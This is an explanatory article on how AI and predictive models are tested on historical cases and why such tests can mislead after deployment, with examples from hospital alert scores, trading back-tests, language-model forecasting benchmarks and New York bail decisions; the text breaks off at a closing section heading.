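# Testing AI systems on past cases, and what such tests miss after deployment

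## What a test on past cases measures

Before anyone uses an AI system, its developers usually test it on past cases. A past case has a recorded outcome, such as a patient who did or did not end up in intensive care, a loan that the borrower did or did not repay, or a storm that came ashore at a known place. The developers give the system the information people had at the time, compare its output with what happened, and report a score. The method is quick and inexpensive, and a bad system can't hurt anyone during the test. Its weakness is that the past cases unfolded without the system, unlike the cases in which people will use it.

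A useful running example is the software many hospitals use to estimate each inpatient's risk of deterioration, meaning a sudden worsening that ends in an emergency call, a move to intensive care or death. One widely installed product, the Epic Deterioration Index, uses 31 clinical measures from the electronic record to calculate a score between 0 and 100, which it updates every 15 minutes. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stanford Hospital adopted it. Staff first checked how well the index predicted deterioration 6 to 18 hours ahead in 6,232 patients. With the alert threshold set at 65, about one alert in five was right, and the alerts caught about one event in five. The hospital then switched the alerts on in four general medical units. A score of 65 sent a message to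 the patient's nurse and physician, who were to meet, go through a checklist and consider what might prevent the deterioration.

The old records could show how well the score identified patients who later deteriorated under the care they received, but not what effect those meetings would have.

### The terms

Training data are the past cases developers use to fit a model. Held-out data are past cases they keep back until the fitting is over, so that the model cannot score well by memorising the answers. Developers hope these cases will serve as a fresh sample, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Held-out cases may come from the same hospital as the training data or from another place or period. Researchers call the second kind of test external validation. For example, *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized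 Adults* tested the Epic index on patients from eight hospitals in the Midwestern United States.

A loss measures how far a prediction was from the outcome. Under squared loss, a prediction of 0.6 for a patient who does deteriorate has a loss of (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. A model's average loss over all the cases of interest is called its risk, a technical term that doesn't refer to danger to the patient.

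Discrimination is how well a model ranks cases. The usual measure, the AUC, is the chance that a random case with the outcome scores above a random case without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The intensive-care model in *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) had an AUC of 0.79, so it ranked a patient who would deteriorate above one who would not about 79% of the time. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. When a calibrated model assigns patients a 10% risk, about 10% of them deteriorate.

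A model can have good discrimination and very poor calibration. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model for ovarian tumours that has an AUC of 0.91. Dividing every probability the model produces by 100 leaves the AUC unchanged, but a woman who almost certainly has cancer would then get a risk estimate so low that her surgeon would be inclined not to perform the operation she needs.

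A decision rule, or policy, turns the information about a case into an action, such as "alert the nurse at 65". Choosing a rule means weighing one kind of error against another. At one threshold, the intensive-care model caught 26.6% of deteriorations and raised roughly three false alerts for every true one. A lower threshold would have caught more deteriorations but produced more alerts. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should follow from the medical consequences of each kind of error, and that good discrimination and calibration alone are not enough to conclude that clinicians should use a model.

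A counterfactual outcome is what would have happened to the same case under a different action. No one observes it, so records of past cases lack it. A randomised trial avoids the need to observe it by choosing at random which cases the system handles, so that the groups differ only by chance and by whether the system handled them. An A/B test is a randomised trial in online business, in which a company shows randomly chosen users one of two versions of a product and compares the results.

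### Four ways of using the past

Developers put old cases to work in four main ways. The methods differ in how much of the recorded world they hold fixed.

| Method | What the developers do | What they hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Score a model on recorded cases kept out of its training | The cases, the information about them and their outcomes |
| Back-test | Run a model or decision rule through past data in time order, as if it had been in use then | The whole course of events, including whatever followed each decision |
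| Replay | Feed logged situations to a new system and compare or grade what it does | The situations, each of which arose under the old system |
| Simulation | Let the system act in an artificial world built partly from past data | In open-loop simulation, the recorded world; in closed-loop simulation, the rules by which the world responds |

In the hospital, a held-out test might set aside a random fifth of last year's patients. A back-test would move through the year from 1 January, giving the model only the measurements staff had charted by each hour. This exposes a model that relies on laboratory results filed later. Both methods score predictions against recorded outcomes.

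Replay suits systems that produce something other than a prediction. If the hospital wants a language model to draft advice for the nurse, it can run the model on a thousand logged situations and ask physicians to grade the drafts. The grades don't show how the advice would have affected patients, because no patient received it. Later entries in the log also don't change in response to the model's advice, so the patient's condition at noon still reflects the care actually given at eleven. In a closed-loop simulation, the simulated patient can improve after an alert, but the programmers have to assume how much the alert helps, which is what the hospital wants to find out.

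### Historical risk and deployment risk

Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, a paper on forecasting in markets where algorithms trade on the forecasts, gives the central distinction a compact form. Write H for the history available at the moment of prediction, f for the model and Y for the outcome. Historical risk is

R₀(f) = E[loss(f(H), Y)],

where E stands for the average over cases that arise under passive observation, while nobody acts on the model's output. Deployment risk, Rₘ(f), has the same model and the same loss in it, but the average now runs over the cases that arise once people or machines do act on the output. The subscript m is the share of the ward, market or traffic that the model reaches. The feedback gap is the difference, Rₘ(f) − R₀(f).

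An invented example shows how the gap arises. Suppose the model gives each of 100 patients a 60% risk, and 60 in every 100 such patients deteriorated last year. The model is perfectly calibrated on those past cases, with an average squared loss of 0.24. After deployment, nurses act on the alerts and prevent half the events. Only 30 patients deteriorate, so the average loss rises to 0.30 and the model looks worse because the nurses prevented events it had predicted. If nurses also halve the events in a group at 20% risk, the loss there falls from 0.16 to 0.10. Patients benefited in both groups, but the gap is +0.06 in the first and −0.06 in the second, so its sign doesn't show whether the model helped or harmed them. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can also harm patients while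 keeping its good discrimination.

The historical figure and the deployment figure are different estimands, the term statisticians use for the quantities a study sets out to estimate. A million more of last year's records would give the historical figure, 0.24, to several decimal places, but they wouldn't bring the estimate any closer to the deployment figure, 0.30.

Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, show exactly where the missing information sits. Give every patient two potential outcomes: Y(0) if no alert fires, Y(1) if one does. Let f(X) be 1 when the patient's data X trigger an alert and 0 otherwise. With the system running, the hospital observes

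Y = Y(0) × (1 − f(X)) + Y(1) × f(X).

Records from before the system contain Y(0) for everybody, including the patients for whom the alert would have fired, but they don't contain Y(1) for anyone. For a model that makes one prediction per patient, they do limit how many events the system could be expected to prevent. An alert can prevent only an event that it precedes, so the expected number of prevented events cannot exceed the number of true positives, the patients whom the model would have flagged and who did deteriorate. If the response to an alert multiplies every patient's risk by some factor ρ, the expected number prevented is (1 − ρ) times the number of true positives. However, ρ can't be estimated from these records, and it may differ between patients. Two models with the same number of true positives could therefore prevent different numbers of events, if one flags mostly people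 beyond help and the other flags mostly people whom treatment would save.

The number of events a system prevents can be close to the ceiling or far below it. Schuler and colleagues simulated patients as points drifting along a line, with a treatment that pushed them back from the danger mark but could come too late. They simulated passive records and then a randomised trial. With alerts at a predicted risk of 0.2, the passive records gave 702 true positives and the trial gave 606 prevented events. With alerts at 0.4, the figures were 348 and 74. Presumably the higher threshold triggered alerts later, when many points had too much momentum for the treatment to work. A developer with only the passive records could not have known that the ceiling was close to the number of prevented events at 0.2 but almost five times too high at 0.4.

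Evidence from Stanford suggests that real outcomes change as well. Gallo and colleagues compared patients whose highest score fell just short of 65 with patients who just reached it, assuming that the two groups differed only in the alert. Escalations of care (emergency team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiopulmonary arrests) were 10.4 percentage points lower among those who just reached 65, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 20.1. The same comparison among patients whose scores clinicians never saw found no significant difference. The interval is wide, the estimate covers only patients near the threshold, and deaths did not change significantly, so this is moderate evidence for the benefit. Even so, any such benefit would distort a re-test of the index on the new records, because every escalation that a meeting prevented would count as a false alarm.

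### The assumption that the world holds still

Every retrospective test relies on the assumption that the system will not change the process that produces cases and outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace doubt about this assumption to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy it described, and he distinguished forecasts of social events from forecasts of natural ones. Machine learning nonetheless developed on the assumption of what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call "an immutable data-generating process".

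Processes also change for reasons unrelated to the system. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) gives the example of an ageing population, which changes a hospital's data whether or not the hospital has a model. Such drift can make a test unreliable, but it will be visible in new records even if nobody turns the system on. Changes that the system causes cannot appear in records made before it was deployed.

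The old records are passive only in the sense that this particular model had no influence on them. Last year's nurses were already acting on something, perhaps an older warning score, and the recorded outcomes reflect how they acted.

The assumption fails most directly when acting on a prediction changes the outcome. The Stanford alerts seem to have made deterioration rarer among the patients they flagged. Fybish and Susnjak note that a bank can instead cause a default by charging a supposedly risky borrower a higher interest rate. People may also adapt to the predictions. In Fybish and Susnjak's example, a patient learns that "high-risk" cases get extra follow-up after discharge and exaggerates symptoms to qualify. Staff can adapt too, for instance by checking less often on patients without an alert.

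Other failures affect the measured outcome only later, or never. If nurses gradually lose the habit of spotting trouble unaided, a test window of a few months will end before the loss shows. A table of scores and escalations also doesn't record the time that a meeting about one patient takes from the others, or whether staff have learned to ignore true alarms after too many false ones.

The assumption roughly holds in some settings. Schmitt derives a bound showing that the feedback gap stays small if the actions that follow from the model are small or barely affect the outcome. The bound does not depend on the model's complexity, so the gap may be small for an elaborate model with little money behind it but large for a simple one that steers a large share of a market.

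Weather is the clearest example, because forecasts don't change it. Google DeepMind's *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI* (2025) reported a test on storms from 2023 and 2024, in which the company's model predicted cyclone positions five days ahead with an average of 140 km less error than the leading physics-based ensemble. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the US National Hurricane Center's review of the 2025 season, found that in live use the model was slightly better than the center's own official Atlantic track forecasts at 12 to 72 hours, and excellent in the eastern North Pacific at 48 to 120 hours. In September 2026 it was again the most accurate track model of the season so far, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

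These results confirm that a model which did well on old storms kept doing well on new ones. They do not confirm the 140 km figure, because they use a different measure. A model's rank often holds up better on new data than its score does. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that in image recognition, rankings of models carry over between datasets but their accuracies do not.

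A forecast does not change a hurricane's course, but a good one leads people to leave the coast, which reduces deaths. A model that predicted storm deaths would therefore be in much the same position as the hospital index.

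## Held-out tests and back-tests, and how they go wrong on their own terms

A test on past cases can produce a misleading score even when the prediction doesn't affect the outcome, as with a storm's track. This usually happens because developers hold back the wrong cases for testing, let the answers leak into the inputs, leave out failures or costs, or run many tests and report only the best one.

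### Choosing which cases to hold back

The simplest held-out test uses a random split. A hospital shuffles its patients from 2024 and 2025, fits a deterioration model on four-fifths of them and scores it on the rest. The score estimates how the model would do on more patients from the same wards in the same two years. The hospital has to split the data by patient rather than by row. The Epic index updates every 15 minutes, so one patient produces 96 rows a day. If some of those rows are in the training set and others are in the test set, a model can score well by recognising the patient.

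With a split by time, the hospital fits the model on data from 2024 and tests it on data from 2025, so the test includes whatever changed in between, such as a new laboratory machine or a bad flu season. A good score shows that the model still worked after those changes, but later changes may be harder to handle. The developers should also leave a gap between the two periods. If the outcome is death within 30 days, nobody knew on 31 December whether a patient who arrived on the 20th would survive the 30 days, so a model fitted that day could not have learned from that patient. Finance researchers call the gap an embargo, and *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in trading, recommends one.

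A rolling back-test, which traders call a walk-forward test, repeats the split by time. The hospital fits a model on data from 2020 to 2022 and tests it on 2023, then refits it with 2023 included and tests it on 2024, and so on. The spread of the scores shows how much the result depends on the year. Each score comes from a different fitted model, so the scores measure the routine of refitting every January on all the data so far, rather than any one model.

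In external validation, researchers freeze the model and test it on records from another hospital. A good score is evidence that the model doesn't depend on the first hospital's habits of testing, charting and coding. It supports using the model at the second hospital as that hospital was when the records were made, and gives weaker support for using it at a third.

*Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) surveys 517 papers on software that recommends items such as films and products, and finds that similarly named data splits could involve different experimental conditions. One team might cut every user's history at the same date, while another holds back each user's last purchase, whenever it happened. The second method can train a model on what other people bought in December and then test it on a purchase made the previous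 March.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known external validation in medicine tested another Epic product, a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the model by 2021. That year, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, by Wong, Otles and colleagues, reported its performance on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC there was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

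Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to fit it to their own patients before using it. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), another Michigan team, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, examined what the AUC had been measuring. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they kept only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and roughly 0.5, no better than chance, when they kept only scores from before a clinician ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis seems to have come from signs in the record that clinicians already suspected it. Some researchers now want every hospital to repeat local validation periodically, because one published result can't show how well a model works at other sites or in later years.

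### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a model's training data or inputs contain information about the answer that would not be available when someone needs the prediction. A typical example is an order for antibiotics, which predicts a diagnosis of sepsis very well because the doctor who wrote it already suspected sepsis.

Later corrections to old records cause leakage too. The energy company Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the original figures, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. A back-test that picks shares for the year 2000 from the revised figures would avoid Enron because of information that investors didn't have at the time.

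Developers can also cause leakage while preparing the data. For example, they might use all their patients' data to pick the 20 measurements that best predict deterioration, and only then split the patients into a training set and a test set. The test patients' outcomes would then have influenced which measurements the model uses. Developers can prevent this in a simple but tedious way, by making every such choice using only the training data and recording when each input became available.

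### Missing failures and missing costs

A back-test of share trading from 2004 might use the companies in today's S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Those companies are in the index partly because they did well after 2004, and companies that went bankrupt are absent, so the test has survivorship bias. In research on investment funds, the estimated effect of this bias is between 0.1% and 0.9% a year, which adds up over two decades. It could be far larger in a back-test on a handful of famous winners.

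Trading costs can turn a back-tested profit into a loss. Suppose a rule earns 10% a year before costs and replaces its whole portfolio every trading day. If each replacement costs 0.05%, costs total about 12.5% a year and the rule loses money.

Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, checked how well some published results for trading agents held up once they dealt with these problems. In these agents, a language model reads news and prices and decides each day whether to buy, sell or hold. Several of the original papers had covered less than a year and fewer than ten shares. Li and colleagues first reran two agents, FinMem and FinAgent, on Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft over the six months in which earlier work had found the agents effective, and charged a standard broker's commission. FinMem's published gain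 on Tesla was 62%, but the rerun gave 20% with one OpenAI model and 5% with another.

The researchers then built a longer back-test, FINSABER, which runs from 2004 to 2024. It draws shares from the S&P 500 as the index stood at the start of each test window, including companies that later left the market. Their main measure was the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. On randomly chosen shares, buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, against 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. On shares that had recently risen, FinAgent had the highest annual return of any method, 14%, but its returns varied so much that its Sharpe ratio was 0.10, against 0.38 for buying and holding.

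### The best of many tries

A back-test can mislead if it was chosen as the best of a hundred, even if it uses clean data, includes every failure and accounts for every cost. The Sharpe ratio makes the size of this problem easy to calculate.

A year has about 252 trading days. For a strategy with no skill, the daily Sharpe ratio estimated from one year of returns has a standard error of about 1/√251, or 0.063. Multiplying a daily Sharpe ratio by √252 makes it annual, so the annual ratio has a standard error of about 1. If a firm tests 100 unrelated strategies with no skill, their estimated annual ratios will scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. On average, about 16 will exceed 1, about 2 will exceed 2, and the best will be about 2.5, so an investor who sees only the best strategy will think it outstanding.

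| Skill-less strategies tried | Expected best annual Sharpe ratio, one year of data | Expected best, ten years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 1.0 |

More data makes a back-test much more reliable, and its reliability falls only slowly as the number of tries grows. But another try takes almost no effort, while years of data are scarce. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, a 2014 paper on this problem, proves that relatively few tries are enough to produce high simulated performance.

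Holding back some data doesn't solve this by itself. If the firm scores all 100 strategies on the held-out year and keeps the best, that strategy may just have been lucky in that year. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, add that a seasoned researcher already knows roughly what markets did in the held-out period. Someone who remembers the crash of 2008 is unlikely to propose a strategy that 2008 would have ruined, even without looking at that year's data.

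#### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction for the number of tries. It starts with the Sharpe ratio that the best of N skill-less strategies would reach on average:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))].

Here V is the variance of the estimated Sharpe ratios, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ, e is 2.718 and γ is a constant, about 0.577. With N = 100 the bracket comes to 2.53, which is the source of the 2.5 above. The second step measures how far the winning strategy's ratio, SR, lies above SR₀:

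DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skew × SR + (kurt − 1)/4 × SR²)].

T is the number of returns, and both ratios are per period, so daily for daily returns. Skew and kurt (kurtosis) describe the shape of the return distribution, which matters because a strategy that earns small steady gains and occasionally takes a huge loss can look safer than it is. The result is the probability that a strategy whose true ratio was SR₀ would produce an estimate below SR.

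If the firm's winner has an annual ratio of 2.5 after 100 tries, its deflated value is about 0.5, the value expected from luck alone. With a single try, the same ratio would have a deflated value of 0.99. To reach 0.95 after 100 tries on one year of data, the winner would need an annual ratio of about 4.3.

*From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) applies the correction to a bet that the share prices of PepsiCo and Coca-Cola will move back together after they drift apart. The best of 901 versions of the trading rule had a Sharpe ratio of 0.28 and a deflated value of 0.42. A value below 0.5 means the winner did worse than the expected best of 901 rules with no skill. The hurdle was much higher in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), which tested trading models with 545 recorded tries and only 139 test days. One strategy had to beat a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 a day, or about 4.1 a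 year, and none of the portfolios came close.

The correction requires an accurate count of tries, N, but people forget or hide their failed attempts. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) describes a system that searches for trading strategies with a language model and automatically logs every distinct strategy it evaluates, so nobody has to estimate N afterwards. The formula also assumes that the tries are independent. The returns of a hundred small variations on one rule rise and fall together, so they are less likely to produce a good result by chance than a hundred independent strategies, and the correction is too large.

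#### The probability of back-test overfitting

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues approached the same problem from the other direction, by asking how often the winner on one half of the data does badly on the other half. The method has five steps:

1. Put the daily profits and losses of every strategy tried into a table, with one column per strategy.
2. Cut the table by date into 16 equal blocks.
3. Take 8 blocks as the first half and the other 8 as the second. There are 12,870 ways to do this.
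4. For each of them, find the best strategy on the first half and look up its rank on the second.
5. Count how often that strategy falls below the median on the second half. This share is the probability of back-test overfitting.

If the ranking on one half of the data doesn't help predict the ranking on the other, the share of splits in which the past winner falls below the median will be around 50%. Above that, choosing the past winner is worse than choosing at random. In one example from Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, the share was 74%, and the winners lost money on the second half in about 78% of the splits. For a real investment strategy, the share was about 4%.

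A low probability of overfitting doesn't guarantee a profit. If every strategy in the table loses money and the same one always loses least, the probability is zero. The measure evaluates how a strategy is chosen and, like the deflated Sharpe ratio, requires a complete list of the strategies tried.

### When the training text contains the future

Language models bring a form of leakage that developers can't remove by cleaning the models' inputs. A model learns from text written up to some date, its training cutoff. If a developer back-tests a model with a 2024 cutoff on trading in 2021, the training text may already describe how that year turned out. *StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 could correctly give the trend of Apple's shares in 2021 without searching the web.

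Hiding company names is one way to check whether a model is relying on memorized prices. In an experiment from *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a trading model that was shown a share's ticker described the share as a defensive blue chip and advised buying more. When the researchers removed the tickers but kept the numbers the same, the model made no trades in any of the 25 cases. This is strong evidence that its decisions depended on stored information about the company, but weaker evidence that it had memorized later prices, since a name also brings in legitimate knowledge, such as the company's industry.

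The obvious remedy is to use only events from after the model's cutoff, but stated cutoffs are unreliable. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for one version of GPT-4o, and the model responded that it had no knowledge of later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents on 15 November. They acknowledge that this could have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a November meeting in October. They suggest adding a few months to the stated cutoff or using the model's release date instead.

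A search tool can also leak later information into a back-test. Paleka and colleagues restricted a web search for "jan 6" to pages from before 2020 and still got prominent results about American politics, although the date had no special link to politics until the Capitol riot of 2021. One page had the wrong date. Others were old, but today's search engine ranks old pages using later information about what turned out to matter.

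Even the choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher uses the question in a 2025 back-test because its answer is now known. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a "yes" could not have been confirmed by 2025, and a model that knows the test date can deduce that the answer is "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, needed no real forecasting for similar reasons. In a third dataset, generated from news reports, weak classifiers answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly by exploiting shortcuts. The fix is to keep only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date.

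Many evaluators check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions settled before and after its training cutoff. They take better scores on the earlier questions as a sign of memorised answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check doesn't work. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the answers could not have been in the training text. They then split each set of questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, which evaluators would normally read as leakage. The likely reason is that models legitimately know more about the period just after their cutoff, and that knowledge then goes out of date. The paper also proves that forecasts and outcomes alone can't distinguish this effect from leakage,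 however many questions the test includes.

Their analysis also suggests why a little leakage matters so much. Suppose a forecast made without leakage gives a probability of 0.6 to an event that did happen, for a squared loss of 0.16. If half-remembered text moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.04, which is three-quarters of the improvement that full memorisation would give.

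Measuring leakage therefore requires information from outside the test. One method is to look for a sudden jump in error exactly at the model's training cutoff, since error should rise gradually if there is no leakage. Another is to compare the model with an older one whose training ended before any of the test events. Using these methods, Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of leakage among current models. In five models that the usual check would have flagged, they found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested, though they could have missed small effects.

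Testing on recent events avoids most of this trouble, but there aren't many of them. StockBench gave 13 language models $100,000 each in simulated money to trade 20 large American shares from March to June 2025, after the models' stated cutoffs. Buying and holding returned 0.4%. Eight of the models beat that, with returns between 1.1% and 2.5%, although the paper's abstract states that most models struggled to outperform it. The results are weak evidence for either conclusion. The test covered only 82 trading days, so an annual Sharpe ratio estimated from it would have a standard error of about 1.8. Returns from repeated runs of the top-ranked model, Kimi-K2, had a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points, more than its lead over buying and holding. The simulation also charged no trading costs. When Chen and colleagues compared a falling market with a rising one, GPT-OSS-120B ranked last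 in the falling market and first in the rising one.

A live test removes the leakage altogether, because the outcomes haven't happened yet when the model makes its decisions. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran models on current share prices and prediction markets and found that success in one market did not carry over to the other, but the test lasted only 50 days, which is again very short.

Forecasting tests have a related weakness even when they contain hundreds of questions, because one event can determine the answers to many of them. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who, before the 2024 American election, assumes that one side will win and answers every question about 2025 accordingly. If the guess is right, this forecaster beats a careful one who allowed for both results. When enough models are compared, the top one is likely to rank first partly because of a lucky guess.

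### What a clean back-test establishes

A back-test that avoids all of these errors gives a sound estimate of what the previous section called historical risk. It estimates about how much error a rule would have had, or how much profit it would have made, on these cases if it had used only the information available at the time and if using it had changed nothing. That is enough to choose between two models for the same task, at least provisionally, and to discard many bad ones before they do harm.

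A bad result is usually more trustworthy than a good one, because most of the errors above raise scores. The FINSABER back-tests overlapped with the period covered by the language models' training text, which should have helped the trading agents. The agents still lost to buying and holding, so they would probably lose without the overlap too.

It takes a lot of data to tell a good strategy from luck, especially if the firm picked it from many. A strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1 is a good one. If it were the only strategy the firm had tried, a typical record of about three years would be enough to tell it from luck at the usual 95% level. If the firm picked it from 100 tries, it would need about 17 years. Few strategies or markets stay the same for that long, partly because other traders find the same signal and crowd the trade. CFA Institute's *Backtests, Causality, and Model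 Risk in Quantitative Investing* (2026) discusses this and other feedback effects.

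## Estimating a new decision rule from records of old decisions

Someone back-testing a trading rule can look up the price of every share, including shares the firm never bought. Many other records have gaps because an earlier decision determined which outcomes could occur. A defendant in jail can't skip a court date, so a court's files show how released defendants behaved but not how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is a recorded outcome. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, past bail decisions hide outcomes that courts' risk-assessment tools are meant to predict, and the same problem occurs well outside criminal justice. A bank finds out whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and a hospital gets a test result only if a doctor orders the test.

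Testing a model only on released defendants, whose outcomes are known, can give misleading results because judges don't release defendants at random. Judges also see things that the file leaves out, such as how a defendant behaves in the courtroom. If a judge released one defendant and jailed another with an identical file, the two may have posed different risks.

### A bail rule tested on New York's records

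*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares judges with a model despite the missing outcomes. Its data cover arrests in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013. Judges made a release decision in 758,027 of these cases, and the researchers set aside about 203,000 for a final check. In the rest, judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear in court. Under New York law, judges are supposed to consider only this risk of flight. The researchers therefore trained their model to predict failure to appear, and "crime" in the main New York results means a missed court date.

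The model's AUC among released defendants was 0.707 in the working-paper version (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017). AUC doesn't measure whether the model would improve on judges' decisions. Even a weak model would help if judges released people at random, but no model could do better than judges who already ranked defendants perfectly.

Judges released some defendants who were very likely to miss court. Among the 1% with the highest predicted risk, judges released almost half, and 56% of those released failed to appear. But the judges might have known this and chosen to jail only people who were even riskier.

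To find out, the researchers used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Within one courthouse, in one month and on one day of the week, the mix of defendants did not seem to depend on how lenient the judge was. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. The comparison, which researchers call contraction, has four steps:

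1. Take the defendants whom the most lenient judges released. All of their outcomes are on record.
2. Jail some of them on paper, starting with the highest predicted risk, until the release rate matches that of a stricter group of judges.
3. Count the missed court dates among those who remain free.
4. Compare this count with the stricter judges' actual results.

Contraction never requires a missing outcome, because the only defendants it adds to the jailed group are ones a judge released. The second most lenient group of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient group and had 9.9% less crime. With the same extra jailing, the model would have cut crime by 20.1%. It could have matched the judges' 9.9% reduction by jailing only 2.8 points more than the most lenient group. The stricter judges seem to have picked their extra detainees from across the whole range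 of risk. Those detainees could all have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about a third did.

This comparison assumes that, at any level of predicted risk, the people released by lenient and strict judges are equally risky on average. If the lenient judges were unusually good at reading people, the model would get credit for their skill. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this by training a model only on defendants released by the most lenient judges, then applying it to defendants released by stricter judges. Its predictions matched what happened, which is fairly good evidence that the lenient judges had no special skill. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and gives the idea a more formal basis. It treats the assignment of judges as an instrumental variable, which affects whether an outcome gets recorded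 but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome.

#### Releasing people whom judges had jailed

Because a city would be unlikely to want a tool that could only jail more people, the researchers also simulated a rule that ranks all defendants by predicted risk and releases the least risky ones until it reaches the city's chosen release rate. This rule releases some people whom judges had jailed, and the records can't show what those people would have done if released. The researchers filled in these missing outcomes with those of released defendants who had similar files.

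In the published estimates, such a rule could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without changing the jailing rate, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. In the working paper's figures, the first option would lower the share of all defendants who miss court dates from 11.3% to about 8.5%, and the second would lower the share in jail from 26.4% to 15.4%.

The filled-in outcomes are the weakest part of this simulation. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of judges who know that gang tattoos signal high risk and jail every young defendant who has one. The files don't mention tattoos, so the simulation would give jailed young defendants the same risk as released ones, none of whom had a tattoo. It would then badly understate the crime that would follow from freeing the jailed defendants.

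They offer two reasons to think the missing outcomes do limited damage. Most of the simulated gain came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and those outcomes are on record. They also tested the worst case, in which everyone whom the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court. The reduction in crime was then about 14%, or 58% of the original estimate, and the reduction in jailing was about 19%, or 44% of the original. Missing outcomes are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

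#### What the simulation assumes about judges

A model can beat judges at predicting missed court dates and still make worse decisions, if judges care about other things too. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted payoff bias. They found a rule trained only on missed court dates would also have reduced re-arrests by 11%, and re-arrests for violent crime by 15%. Members of minority groups made up 88.9% of those in jail under the judges and 90.1% under the main version of the rule, but the published paper reports that a rule could achieve the gains while reducing racial disparities. The researchers chose to study bail because the law has judges decide a narrow question. They warn against drawing the same conclusion about sentencing, where judges also weigh deterrence, retribution and remorse.

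The simulation assumes that judges follow every recommendation, though courts that adopt risk scores usually let judges overrule them. Overrides would increase or reduce the gains depending on how well judges chose them, and Kleinberg and colleagues say that only an experimental pilot could show which would happen.

The simulation also assumes that every case is a choice between release and jail, which leaves out bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that people who post bail have a financial incentive to return to court. They might return less often under a rule that released them without bail.

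Ashesh Rambachan's later paper on New York City also found evidence, beyond this simulation, that judges make predictable errors. It estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. That estimate doesn't show how much a particular tool would help.

### Replay of logged choices

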